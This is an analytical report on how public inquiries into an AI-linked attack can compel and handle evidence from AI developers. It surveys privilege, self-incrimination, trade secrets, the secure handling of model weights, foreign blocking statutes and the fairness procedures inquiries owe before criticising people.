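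Comer's letter, which was not about AI safety, cited press reports that some employees had stayed out of a Slack channel about a proposed investment because they feared that what they wrote might end up in court. If a developer produces few internal messages, its staff may have avoided writing things down. Investigators should also ask for calendars and call records, and ask witnesses who talked to whom.

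### Canada's joint investigation of OpenAI

In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent. The commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the next month. The four commissioners published their findings in May 2026. By then OpenAI had released several successors to the version of ChatGPT that prompted the complaint.

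The federal commissioner could summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and enter business premises, much as a Canadian commission of inquiry might. He could not order OpenAI to change anything or fine it for breaking privacy law, but he could make recommendations, negotiate an agreement or take the company to the Federal Court. The three provincial regulators could issue binding orders, and Quebec's could also impose financial penalties.

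The same four offices had used this combination against Clearview AI. They published joint findings in February 2021, the company rejected their recommendations, and the three provincial offices ordered it to comply that December. A joint investigation can therefore gather evidence once and use it under several laws. This spares the company and the regulators four separate investigations, though the slowest participant can delay the others.

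The OpenAI investigation would only partly help anyone examining the Tumbler Ridge shootings. It was about how the company handled personal information, and it began almost three years before the attack. Investigators need different records to learn why staff banned a user and did not call the police.

### What an inquiry can take from these bodies

The AI Office may hold a document that an inquiry needs but be unable to share it. EU officials and the experts they appoint have a duty of professional secrecy, and Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and source code in particular. The article lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. A temporary British inquiry is not a regulator, so it would probably need a British regulator to request the document, and that regulator might not be allowed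 to share it with the inquiry.

Canadian law also restricts what the federal commissioner can disclose. He can share information with provincial and some foreign counterparts, and can publish what the public interest requires. But neither he nor his staff can normally be called as witnesses about what they learned in an investigation, so an inquiry may get only the published report from them.

The developer's own copies are easier to obtain. Regulation 2026/1755 restricts what a company may do with documents that it reads in the Commission's file, but that does not stop an inquiry from asking the company for records that were its own to begin with. The inquiry into the Leeds attack could add an item like this to its demand:

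> Produce your answers to any request that a regulator, attorney general or legislature has made since 1 September 2025 about how you monitor conversations for signs of violence. Include the supporting documents you supplied. If a law forbids you to produce an item, identify the item and the law.

The developer has already found these records and had its lawyers check them, so it would struggle to claim that the search was too expensive. The inquiry would still need the power to demand them, and a developer with no British subsidiary could object as it would to any other notice.

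Investigators can also check a developer's answers to different bodies against one another. Suppose the developer told the AI Office that staff review every serious safety flag within a day. If the reviewers' log shows that nobody opened the Leeds attacker's chats for a week, counsel to the inquiry can ask about the discrepancy at the hearing. The developer may still have been honest, because it may define "serious" narrowly, so counsel should get the definition before accusing anyone of misleading a regulator.

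Information can pass more freely to the AI Office than from it. The Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, and an inquiry that finds signs of a breach could file a complaint or send the Office its published evidence. The Office might then investigate and publish something the inquiry could use. Planning hearings around this would be unwise, since the Office decides what to pursue and when.

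Britain has one example of a regulator collecting evidence for someone else's investigation. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a coroner examining a child's death can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information from an online service about what the child saw or did there. A 2025 law lets Ofcom make the service keep the child's data in the meantime. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The arrangement does not extend to adults' deaths or to commissions of inquiry, and the Act does not cover every chatbot. Parliament would probably help an inquiry more by widening the arrangement than by raising the fine for ignoring a notice.

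No comparable arrangement exists between countries. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, and two other organisations. The organisations point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify information such as computing use and test results. They also support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a dangerous system. These ideas would mainly strengthen permanent bodies. A temporary inquiry would still have to ask the developer for evidence unless the rules also let those bodies pass it on.

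### Burden, trade secrets and duplicated demands

A developer answering to all these investigators has some reasonable complaints. By November 2026 OpenAI faced the AI Office, the group of states, Alabama, a congressional committee and the publishers' lawsuit, each with its own deadlines and definitions. The engineers who know where the logs are may also keep the safety systems running. A small company among the 30 that received copyright questions might have no lawyer who has ever answered a regulator.

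Inconsistent definitions do more harm than the number of letters. One investigator may count any unauthorised access as an incident, while another counts only access that caused damage. A company could truthfully report nine incidents to the first and two to the second, then be accused of hiding seven. An inquiry can avoid this by starting from a definition a regulator has already used and asking separately about incidents that fall outside it.

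The complaint about duplication is much weaker when investigators ask for copies of records already produced. It is stronger when a second body wants a fresh search of the same systems, and that body should then explain what the first search missed. For example, regulators may have asked about safety policies but not for the messages in which staff discussed one man's account.

Inquiries should be more careful with trade secrets. A small team is unlikely to match the security that EU rules require of outside evaluators, so it should usually leave a model's weights with the developer. It has less reason to drop a request for reviewers' notes or the developer's rules on when to call the police, which may embarrass the company but would be of little use to a competitor. If those records contain something valuable, such as the exact score that triggers a safety flag, the inquiry can black out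 that detail before sharing the records.

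## Answering a refusal to produce

A developer can accept that a notice binds it and still refuse to hand over particular records. The inquiry should make the developer identify each record it is withholding and the rule it relies on, because legal privilege can keep a document from the inquiry altogether, while commercial secrecy usually affects only who else may see the document once the inquiry has it. Landmark Chambers' *Public inquiry webinar* advises British recipients that the public interest overrides most duties of confidence, even for medical records and private conversations.

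### Legal privilege

Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and some documents prepared for a lawsuit. The rules differ between countries. In the UK, under section 22 of the Inquiries Act 2005, nobody has to give an inquiry anything that a civil court could not make them produce. According to the explanatory notes, this protection covers a lawyer's advice to a witness on how to present evidence to the inquiry itself.

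| Inquiry | Can privilege defeat a demand? | Who can read a disputed document? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | A court; the Act gives the chair no express power to do so |
| Australia, federal | Yes, if the company claims it in time and the claim succeeds | The commissioner |
| New South Wales and Victoria, royal commissions | No | The commission, since it gets the document anyway |
| Canada, federal | Yes, because the Act has no explicit words removing it | A court |
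| New Zealand | Yes | The inquiry, or an independent person it chooses |

Under Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902*, a developer claiming privilege over a document must do so before the deadline for producing it. The commissioner can then demand the document to check the claim. If she accepts the claim, she must return the document and disregard it in her report. If she rejects the claim, she can use the document, and a developer that still withholds it commits an offence unless a court has upheld the privilege. *Document production in the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion* (Stevenson, Palihakkara and Rothe, 2026) describes the privilege as "mostly abrogated", which seems too strong, since a valid claim made on time still succeeds.

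The Australian procedure is quick, but the commissioner may have to disregard something she has read. New Zealand avoids this problem by allowing an independent person to read the documents instead, and a British chair could propose the same arrangement by agreement. The chair should first ask for a list giving each document's date, author, recipients and purpose, which will be enough to rule out many weak claims.

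### Safety reviews run through lawyers

Suppose that the day after the Leeds attack, the developer's chief lawyer hires a law firm, which hires engineers to find out why nobody called the police. The engineers report to the law firm, and the developer claims privilege over everything they handled.

The claim of privilege fails for the chat logs, the safety flags and the reviewers' notes. They existed before lawyers were involved, and copying them to a lawyer does not make them privileged. The inquiry can also ask the reviewers what they did. The engineers' report is harder to judge, because English and Australian courts ask what its dominant purpose was. The report is probably privileged if the developer mainly wanted legal advice, but not if it mainly wanted to repair its safety system.

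Courts have often rejected claims of legal privilege after data breaches. The Australian telecoms company Optus lost such a claim in 2024 over a review by the consultancy Deloitte, partly because it had publicly presented the review as a way to learn from the breach. In 2020 a judge in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report because the bank would have commissioned something similar even without a lawsuit. An Ontario court held in 2024 that LifeLabs, a medical testing company, could not make the facts of a breach privileged by putting them in a privileged document.

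An inquiry should ask who received the engineers' report, whether anyone changed the product because of it, and whether the company ran any other review. If the board, the insurers and the safety team all used the report, legal advice was probably not its main purpose.

A developer might be willing to show the inquiry a privileged report but reasonably fear losing the privilege elsewhere. English law lets a company share a privileged document for a limited purpose, but most American courts treat voluntary disclosure to one authority as giving up the privilege against everyone. The safer compromise is for an engineer to sign a new statement that sets out the facts and leaves out the advice. Another compromise, which the law firm Lander & Rogers suggests for Australian inquiries, is to release some information for inspection only.

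### Self-incrimination

A witness at a British inquiry can refuse to give evidence that might incriminate them, their spouse or their civil partner. English law extends this protection to companies. The protection covers only offences under UK law, so a safety reviewer who fears prosecution only in the United States has no automatic right to refuse.

The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can remove much of a witness's reason to stay silent by promising that prosecutors will not use the witness's evidence against them, except in a prosecution for lying to the inquiry. But the promise does not bind prosecutors in California, and an inquiry may not want to ask for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who chairs the inquiry into British special forces in Afghanistan, declined to seek a promise covering all witnesses but left open seeking them for individuals, as Farbey (2026) recounts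 in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*.

In Australia, a witness must answer even if the answer is incriminating, unless prosecutors have already charged them with the offence and the case is unfinished. Section 6DD of the Act stops courts from admitting the answer against that person in most later cases, but police may still follow up what they learn from it. Witnesses in Canada must usually answer too, but section 13 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms stops prosecutors from using the testimony to incriminate them, except in prosecutions for perjury or giving contradictory evidence. Canadian courts can also exclude evidence that police would not have found without the testimony.

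In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to testify against themselves, but companies have no such right. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if the records incriminate that employee. An American court could therefore order a developer to produce its reviewers' notes, but a reviewer who feared prosecution could refuse to explain them.

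The fear has to be of American prosecution, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a risk of prosecution abroad is not enough. An American who testifies to a foreign body may still have some protection at home. In 2017 the federal appeals court in New York threw out the convictions of two former bankers because prosecutors had used testimony that a British regulator had compelled. That ruling does not bind courts in California, and it protects only compelled answers. An engineer's lawyer might therefore prefer that the engineer testify under a notice, even an unenforceable one.

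### Trade secrets and restriction orders

Section 19 of the Inquiries Act 2005 lets a chair make a restriction order limiting who may attend a hearing or who may see or publish evidence. A minister can impose the same limits by notice. The chair must weigh the harm that secrecy would prevent against the damage to public confidence, and must also consider any promise of confidentiality under which a witness got the information and the likely delay and cost. The Act counts damage from disclosing "commercially sensitive information" as harm, so a developer can object that disclosure would reveal its trade secrets, but the chair does not have to give them priority.

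In Australian royal commissions, a party that wants a document kept from the public has to explain what harm publication would cause. Stevenson and colleagues report that such requests have succeeded where publication would reveal an agency's operational methods. By analogy, a commissioner should withhold the parts of a safety manual that would teach people to evade the developer's safety filter, but should publish a rule that staff may ignore a threat for three days. Australia's Royal Commissions Act has long excused witnesses from disclosing a "secret process of manufacture". A developer might argue that this covers its training methods, although the words were written with factories in mind.

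A government may also have secrets to protect. If a state laboratory has tested whether the Leeds model can help make weapons, ministers could claim public interest immunity, a rule that lets a court or inquiry withhold evidence whose disclosure would damage the public interest. In Britain the inquiry panel reads the material, weighs the harm of disclosure against the case for openness, and can order full, partial or no disclosure. The developer cannot withhold its own test results just by labelling them "national security".

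A chair can use secret material by blacking out details, publishing a summary, or hearing a witness in a closed session. She can also set up a confidentiality ring, a named group who may read the material but promise not to pass it on, sometimes not even to their own clients. English courts often use rings in disputes about trade secrets, where a rival's lawyers need to read documents that the rival must not see.

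### The Afghanistan Inquiry and the cost to fairness

Haddon-Cave's inquiry uses closed hearings for military witnesses' evidence about the operations it is investigating. In June 2025 he approved a more restricted kind, called Green Hearings, for witnesses whose evidence included an account of someone being shot in the head while asleep. Only essential inquiry staff, about ten senior civilian decision-makers at the Ministry of Defence and their legal advisers were to have access. He found this necessary to protect national security and the witnesses, and to make sure they testified.

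The legal team for about 150 serving and former military personnel asked him to admit just one senior barrister, one junior barrister and one solicitor. He refused, and he also refused to postpone the hearings until the 14-day period for challenging his decision had passed. The hearings were over by 4 August.

One of the team's clients, a former senior officer known as IIA126, went to the High Court. He feared that the inquiry would criticise him, and that he might later be prosecuted, based on evidence that neither he nor his lawyers had seen. He asked for a confidentiality ring so that he or his lawyers could read the secret material for the court case, but Farbey refused on 11 August 2026.

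She accepted that the lawyers were trustworthy and skilled at handling secrets, but worried that they might accidentally reveal something through body language or a "pregnant silence" when IIA126 asked a question. He might know enough from his old job to work out the rest. To be safe, the lawyers might have had to stop speaking to him altogether. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates read the material and argue for him instead, but they are not responsible to him.

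This protects secrets well but weakens the defence. A special advocate may not know which detail in a secret statement is wrong, because the person who would recognise the mistake cannot read it. IIA126's own lawyers know the inquiry's evidence far better than the special advocates do. Farbey thought this mattered less in a case about legal fairness than it would in a dispute over the facts. But an inquiry is mostly a dispute over facts, so her reasoning does little to justify a chair excluding lawyers from hearings. She left the question of whether Haddon-Cave had acted lawfully in excluding them for the court to consider later.

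The ruling should not give a developer much help in resisting a confidentiality ring for trade secrets. Farbey stressed that each case depends on its facts, and hers concerned national security and the safety of witnesses. A developer might lose money if a rival learned how its safety filter worked, but a reviewer accused of ignoring a warning might lose her career if she could not see the log that supposedly proved it. The inquiry should show her that log or not rely on it against her.

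Restriction orders can also outlast their purpose. The BBC asked Haddon-Cave to let it name two senior officers because, it said, their roles were already widely known. The bereaved Afghan families supported the BBC because secrecy was part of what the inquiry was set up to examine. He refused, for reasons that were partly secret, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Open Ruling on the BBC's Further Application dated 2 February 2026*. In 2023 he had acknowledged that senior people who might face adverse findings needed more careful consideration. On that basis, an AI inquiry could give junior reviewers anonymity from the start, require executives to justify it individually, and review each order before the report.

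### Why model weights should usually stay where they are

A restriction order allows someone to be punished for leaking a model's weights, but it cannot get them back. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model, remove its safeguards and make more copies. An inquiry that held the weights of a leading model would attract thieves, including foreign intelligence services, and few inquiries have the staff to keep them out. American export controls might also stop the developer from sending the weights to Britain.

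Investigators can answer most questions about the Leeds attack from the model's answers alone, so the weights can stay on the developer's machines. Before testing, an expert should check the files against the hash recorded when the developer preserved them, to confirm that they are the right version. The expert should then choose the test questions, put them to the model, and take away the results. If investigators need to look inside the model, they can do so in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection, as experts often do with source code in American patent cases.

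The drawback is that the developer controls the workspace. In the New York copyright case, the publishers' experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the publishers complained that OpenAI engineers had erased a large part of the experts' work from one of the machines. OpenAI replied that a change the publishers had requested had removed folder structures and some file names, and that it had no reason to think any files were lost. Investigators should get a written agreement that nobody will alter their workspace without notice, and should save their results elsewhere every day.

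Copying would be justified if the developer was about to close or if someone had already tampered with the files. Even then, the copy would be better kept in a specialist government laboratory than in the inquiry's office.

### Other people's conversations

Privacy law rarely lets a company ignore a valid domestic order, but it can affect how much the company has to produce. Geist's *Ontario Court Confirms PIPEDA Not a Litigation Shield* describes a company that could not use Canada's privacy law to avoid disclosure, because the law has an exception for court rules. In another Ontario case, the court let BMW black out irrelevant personal data if disclosing it would harm the person concerned, according to *International comity prevails* (2024) by Fasken, BMW's lawyers. An inquiry could accept the same arrangement for strangers whom the man in Leeds mentioned, provided its own lawyers could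 check the blacked-out passages.

An inquiry into how a chatbot treats users in general can ask for a sample, as the New York publishers did, rather than risk rejection by asking for too much. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ex Parte, Not Carte Blanche* (2026) reports that Canada's Federal Court of Appeal rejected a demand for data on billions of items in an investigation of fake reviews on Amazon, because such orders must be reasonable in scope.

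Removing names from chats protects users less than it seems to, because someone who tells a chatbot about a rare illness, a small employer and a recent divorce may still be easy to identify. To reduce that risk, investigators can have the developer search the chats on its own systems while an outside expert watches. The investigators then take only the totals and a few examples with identifying details changed.

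British data protection law covers only living people, so it does not protect a dead attacker's own information in his chats. But the chats may also contain information about living people, such as his mother's health or a friend's affair. A victim may have used the same chatbot, and her parents may want the inquiry to read her last conversations without letting a newspaper print them. The chair can meet both wishes with a restriction order. Before publishing anything intimate about living people, the chair should also warn those she can find.

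### When a foreign law forbids disclosure

France's 1968 blocking statute forbids people to give foreign authorities certain economic, commercial and technical information, or to collect it as evidence for foreign proceedings, outside official channels. heise online reports that France strengthened the statute in 2022. Companies must now report foreign demands to SISSE, an office in the economy ministry, which gives an opinion on whether the statute applies. The Canadian province of Quebec has a similar law from 1958, which restricts sending business records out of the province at a foreign authority's request.

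Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A commission of inquiry is arguably neither kind of body, but few Chinese companies would want to rely on that argument. If the developer has published its model's weights, investigators can test the model without help from China, but they would still lack the training records.

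Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts foreign orders to disclose personal data but leaves room for companies to disclose it on other grounds. Such an order is recognised or enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, as National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities* (2024) explains. Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR* describes a two-step test, under which a company that receives a foreign request needs a lawful reason to disclose the data and a lawful ground for sending it abroad. For a British inquiry, the second step is fairly easy because the EU has decided that Britain protects personal data adequately.

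American judges weigh these laws under *Aérospatiale*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision. People hurt when a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa had sued its makers, which argued that the blocking statute forbade them to send documents except through the Hague Evidence Convention. The court held that using the convention was optional and that a foreign statute could not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. Judges should consider:

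- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far each country's interests would suffer.

Many judges also ask whether the company really risks punishment. French companies have often lost on this point, since the best-known conviction under the statute, upheld by France's highest court in 2007, led only to a €10,000 fine on a lawyer. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view of foreign criminal laws in a 2019 case about Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. Because section 22 excuses only what a civil court could not order, a foreign ban does not automatically defeat an inquiry's notice. The developer would have to argue under section 21(4) that the demand was unreasonable.

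The Ottawa judge in the OVHcloud case also treated weak enforcement of the French law as a reason to order disclosure. If every court does this, France can protect its law only by prosecuting someone, probably an employee who had no say in the decision. Geist (2026) avoids the conflict by saying that a Canadian production order does not legally bind a company abroad, which is a narrower view of Canadian power than the judge took.

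### A developer caught between two countries

Suppose the developer of the Leeds chatbot is in Paris instead of San Francisco. Its London subsidiary has a contractual right to the parent's records, so the inquiry serves the subsidiary with a notice for the man's chats, the reviewers' notes and the design of the safety filter. The parent replies that sending them would be a crime in France.

The chair should first ask for anything already in London, which the subsidiary can probably hand over without involving France. The man may also have his own copy of the chats. For the rest, she can require the developer to get SISSE's opinion on each type of record and show it to her. The filter's design is clearly technical information. The notes look less like a commercial secret, but the chair should not rely on that argument, because in the OVHcloud case SISSE wrote in May 2024 and again in January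 2025 that it would be illegal to give even account details directly to the Canadian police.

If SISSE objects, the inquiry should next try an official channel. No treaty lets the inquiry request the evidence itself, so it would have to rely on the police in a criminal case, or on an English court's letter of request if the victims sued. The chair should keep the notice in force but extend the deadline to allow time for this. Inspectors should not go to Paris to read the files themselves, because the statute also covers people who seek evidence in France for foreign proceedings.

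If those routes failed, perhaps because the attacker was dead and nobody was suing, the chair would have to decide whether to ask the High Court to enforce the notice, knowing that someone in Paris might be prosecuted for obeying it. Asking the court would be defensible for the reviewers' notes, which nobody else has, if the French authorities had refused every alternative. It would not be defensible for the filter's design, because experts could learn much of what they needed by testing the filter from London.

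### The companies' best case

A developer that has done nothing wrong may still hold its users' most private writing. Its best argument for refusing to produce records is the harm that could follow if it complies. If it gives a British inquiry one man's chats under a notice that no court has approved, less scrupulous governments will demand the same, perhaps for a dissident's account. It also cannot get the records back if a temporary body with a small budget loses them. And if investigators can read every frank internal review, staff will write fewer of them, which would make the product more dangerous.

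These are good reasons to insist on safeguards. In *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty*, written for a law firm that advises companies, Bernier (2026) says it is more realistic to "manage" foreign access to data than to block it. A developer can offer inspection instead of copies, ask a judge to rule on a disputed demand, and refuse any demand that names no incident or account. If the developer publishes that policy and applies it to every government, the British case becomes a precedent for narrow demands.

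Inquiries may give too little weight to the worry about internal reviews. Airlines and investigators face the same problem with pilots' reports of their own mistakes, and many countries restrict the use of those reports to punish people. An inquiry cannot decide liability, so it could offer similar protection by promising not to publish a reviewer's candid criticism of colleagues unless a finding depended on it. But the developer cannot reasonably withhold the only records of why nobody called the police, because without them the victims' families and the public would have to take its word for what happened.

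## Treating people and companies fairly before criticising them

Once an inquiry panel has the reviewers' notes and staff messages from the Leeds case, it will probably want to criticise some of the people in them. The panel cannot punish anyone, but a safety manager it blames in its report for ignoring a warning may never find similar work again and has no right to appeal against the panel's opinion.

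The law makes inquiries act fairly because their reports can harm people. The harm may be to their reputations or other interests, according to *Nature and Purpose of Commissions of Inquiry*, a Canadian legal text. Léo Landreville, an Ontario judge, left the bench in 1967, a year after a royal commission had examined his conduct, and was still in court over the commission a decade later (Collier, 1977, *Léo A. Landreville v. The Queen*). British doctors must tell their regulator if a public inquiry criticises them over something that calls their fitness to practise into question, according to Browne Jacobson's *Self referral to regulatory bodies following an inquest*. AI safety staff have no such regulator, but future employers can still read an inquiry's criticism of them.

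A report can also shape lawsuits, because claimants can use the published evidence to decide whom to sue and which documents to demand. Under an English rule from 1943, however, a civil court would not normally accept an inquiry's findings as proof that a developer was negligent.

### From the Salmon principles to the blood inquiry

In 1966 a royal commission chaired by Lord Justice Salmon reviewed how British tribunals of inquiry treated witnesses. It proposed six principles, which Commonwealth Lawyers Association's *The duty to act fairly and Commissions of Inquiry* discusses. In short:

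1. An inquiry should involve a person only if it is satisfied that circumstances affecting them exist and that it means to investigate them.
2. Before the person testifies, the inquiry should tell them of any allegations against them and the substance of the evidence.
3. They should have time to prepare and a lawyer's help, normally at public expense.
4. Their own lawyer should be able to question them, and they should be able to state their case in public.
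5. The inquiry should hear the relevant witnesses they want, if it reasonably can.
6. Their lawyer should be able to cross-examine anyone whose evidence may affect them.

Successive governments did little about the report. Hansard (1978) records Lord Morris, a relative of Salmon's, complaining in the House of Lords of the governments' "disheartening indifference". Many inquiries followed the principles anyway, and lawyers began to call the notice of allegations a Salmon letter. The sixth principle is the hardest to follow. If 30 members of a developer's staff faced criticism and each had a lawyer who could cross-examine the other 29, the hearings might become unworkably long.

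In 1969 the government appointed inspectors to investigate Pergamon Press, the company of the publisher Robert Maxwell, after a takeover bid collapsed. They reported in 1971 that he was not someone who could "be relied on to exercise proper stewardship of a publicly quoted company". Maxwell sued, arguing that they should have shown him their criticisms first. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017) mentions a judge's view that he should have had a chance to respond, but not the outcome of the case. In 1974 the Court of Appeal ruled against him, finding that the inspectors had put the substance of the allegations to him in interviews and did not have to go back to him with their provisional conclusions.

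"Maxwellisation", the practice of showing people draft criticisms before publication, is named after Robert Maxwell, who sued the inspectors and lost. Inquiries adopted it largely to avoid similar lawsuits.

*Mahon v Air New Zealand* arose from the November 1979 crash of a sightseeing flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed all 257 people aboard. Peter Mahon, the judge who held the royal commission, found that the airline had changed the route in the aircraft's navigation computer without telling the crew. He also accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies", although he had never told them that he suspected an organised deception. He ordered the company to pay NZ$150,000 in costs, but New Zealand's Court of Appeal quashed that order, and the Privy Council in London upheld the court's decision in October 1983.

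The Privy Council held that a finding needs some evidence that logically supports it, and that anyone at risk of an adverse finding must know of the risk and have a chance to offer evidence against it. If an inquiry has questioned a developer's staff about a mistake and later suspects that they conspired to hide it, the inquiry must therefore tell them of that suspicion and let them offer evidence against it.

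*Ainsworth* extended similar protection to companies in Australia. Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission had recommended in a report that the Ainsworth group, which made gaming machines, be kept out of the state's industry. It had not heard from the group first. In 1992 the High Court of Australia decided that it could not quash the report, because the report had no legal effect, but it declared that the commission had treated the group unfairly. Harm to a business reputation was enough to require a hearing, so a developer can complain of unfairness even if a report names none of its staff.

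In Canada, Horace Krever led an inquiry into how thousands of Canadians had caught HIV and hepatitis C from donated blood. On the last scheduled day of hearings, in December 1995, he sent confidential notices of possible misconduct findings to 95 people, companies and governments. Many asked the courts to stop him, but in 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada let him continue. It held that a commissioner may find misconduct but should avoid wording that sounds like a verdict of legal liability. It also held that notices should be as detailed as possible and may come late if recipients still have time to answer. After this ruling, a commissioner could write a frank notice without seeming to have prejudged the case.

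Courts have not always required a Salmon letter. Calder Hart, who had run a state construction company in Trinidad and Tobago, complained that a commission there had not sent him one. According to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association, the judge decided that the commission's terms of reference had already given Hart notice of the findings it might make.

### How a British inquiry warns people

Under rule 13 of *The Inquiry Rules 2006*, the panel of a statutory inquiry in Britain may not include "explicit or significant criticism" of a person in a report unless the chair has sent them a warning letter and given them a reasonable opportunity to respond. Read literally, the word "or" means that the rule also covers mild criticism if it is explicit.

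A person can receive a warning letter without having testified. A chair may also write much earlier, when someone faces criticism at a hearing or when the evidence only implies it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Protocol for Warning Letters* adds that the inquiry will contact the next of kin of anyone who has died.

Under rule 15, a letter about an explicit criticism must state the criticism, the facts that the chair thinks support it, and the evidence for those facts. If readers could only infer the criticism, the letter need only refer to the evidence. The chair may enclose copies of the evidence. Scotland's equivalent rule, *Warning letters*, also requires the chair to invite a written statement.

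Rule 14 requires the inquiry team to keep the letter confidential until the chair signs the report, and the recipient to do so until the report is published. Until then, recipients may show the letter to their recognised lawyer, but need the chair's permission to show it to anyone else. Some chairs give general permission in advance. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Protocol on Warning Letters* (2025) lets recipients tell their immediate line manager, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry allowed them to tell their employer. An AI inquiry should not give either permission. A reviewer's best defence may be that her manager told her to close the case, and the manager could put pressure on her if he knew she had a letter.

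The rules set no fixed time for a reply. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry tries to give about four weeks' notice that a letter is coming, and asks recipients to request any extension at least 48 hours before the deadline. The Lampard Inquiry's *Protocol on Rule 13 Warning Letters and the Opportunity to Respond Process* takes account of how fully hearings have already covered the issues. Recipients of that inquiry's letters reply on a form with a signed statement of truth, and the chair may publish their replies.

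The chair must consider each reply, but these inquiries do not tell recipients whether a reply has changed the report. Under rule 16, the panel must weigh evidence without regard to whether it sent a letter. If a reply leads the panel towards harsher criticism, or towards blaming someone else, the panel must send another letter.

The Lampard Inquiry also lets people respond earlier if someone else names them in evidence. This would suit an inquiry into a developer, because staff messages often contain offhand remarks about colleagues who will never be witnesses.

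### Lawyers, money and questions

A witness or core participant can appoint a lawyer, whom the chair must recognise under rule 6. The chair can pay for the lawyer from public funds, but the Covid, Horizon and Lampard inquiries generally refuse to pay for large organisations, or for individuals whose employers could be expected to pay.

That policy saves money but creates a problem for a developer's employees, because a lawyer paid by the company may find that the company's best defence is to blame the reviewer. The chair should ask early whether the reviewer's interests conflict with the company's. If they do and the company will not pay for a separate lawyer, the chair should pay for one.

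Rule 10 gives witnesses' lawyers much less scope to ask questions than Salmon proposed. Normally only the panel and counsel to the inquiry question witnesses. The chair may let a witness's own lawyer question that witness afterwards. A core participant's lawyer can apply to question any witness, and another witness's lawyer can apply if the two witnesses' evidence is directly related. The application must list the issues and explain why the questions are needed.

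A chair can give lawyers more freedom to question experts than to question other witnesses. The Lampard Inquiry's *Protocol on the questioning of witnesses in oral hearings under rule 10* says that the chair intended to let a few lawyers question expert witnesses directly at the October 2026 hearings. In the Leeds case, the reviewer might have told her lawyer which warnings never appeared on her screen, so the lawyer could question the expert about them better than counsel to the inquiry could.

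### Canada and New Zealand

Section 13 of Canada's Inquiries Act forbids a report "against any person" until that person has had reasonable notice of the alleged misconduct and a full opportunity to be heard, in person or through a lawyer. The notice is compulsory, as in Britain, but the Act does not specify what it must contain. The duty applies to a "charge of misconduct", which seems a higher threshold than an explicit criticism, so a remark that a reviewer could have written clearer notes would probably not count.

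New Zealand's 2013 Act lets the inquiry decide how to give people a chance to answer criticism. Before making an adverse finding, the inquiry must be satisfied that the person knows the basis for the finding and has had a chance to respond "at any time during the course of the inquiry". An interview that covers both could therefore be enough. When choosing core participants, who have a right to give evidence and make submissions, the inquiry must consider whether a person may face serious criticism. It can recommend public funding for a lawyer, taking account of hardship. It can also order one participant to disclose a particular document to another, which would help a former employee who no longer has access to the developer's systems.

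The New Zealand Parliament added another protection in June 2026. If publishing a public inquiry's report would endanger someone's fair trial, the minister can delay the report or first present a version without the harmful parts.

### Does the process delay and soften reports?

JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* reports that Robert Francis, who chaired the inquiry into deaths at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, thought warning letters had added at least six months to his work. However, the longest waits came in investigations that the 2006 rules did not apply to.

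The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, is the best known. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, announced it in June 2009 and expected it to take a year. It finished its hearings in 2011 and published its report on 6 July 2016. Patterson, in *Chilcot delays*, takes a statement Chilcot issued in August 2015 to mean that Maxwellisation was a major cause of the delay.

A dispute about secrecy delayed Chilcot's draft criticisms by a year. He had hoped to send them out in October 2013, but he told MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that he first needed to know which secret documents he could publish. He and the government settled the last details in September 2014, and the first drafts went out in October. Another 21 months passed before publication, about a quarter of the inquiry's life, but the panel also had to revise and edit the report in that time. By February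 2015, Chilcot had seen no evidence that recipients were stalling. According to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, he later told MPs that the recipients' replies had alerted the panel to relevant documents it had not seen.

The report on the collapse of the bank HBOS, written by two financial regulators, is a better example for critics of Maxwellisation. Replies to its draft criticisms delayed it for 14 months. Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation critiquing the critics* counts 1,425 comments from 35 people and their lawyers, about 41 each. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2016), an MP quoted a statement by Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complaining of "interminable argument" about every detail.

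Tyrie's committee commissioned a review from the barrister Andrew Green and colleagues, who reported in November 2016. They concluded that the law requires a fair opportunity to respond, but not a separate round of letters to everybody. Someone who has already answered the substance of a criticism in an interview need not get another chance. Letters should be used at the end to reach people the inquiry has missed, and 21 days is usually long enough to reply.

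In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Green told MPs that of the ten financial reports his team examined, only the HBOS report had been disproportionately delayed. He thought the problem had probably started before the draft was sent out, because the regulators seemed to have shown witnesses few documents before interviewing them. The regulators eventually had to release 71 documents to people who needed them to respond to the draft. An AI inquiry would risk the same problem if it interviewed engineers without showing them the logs.

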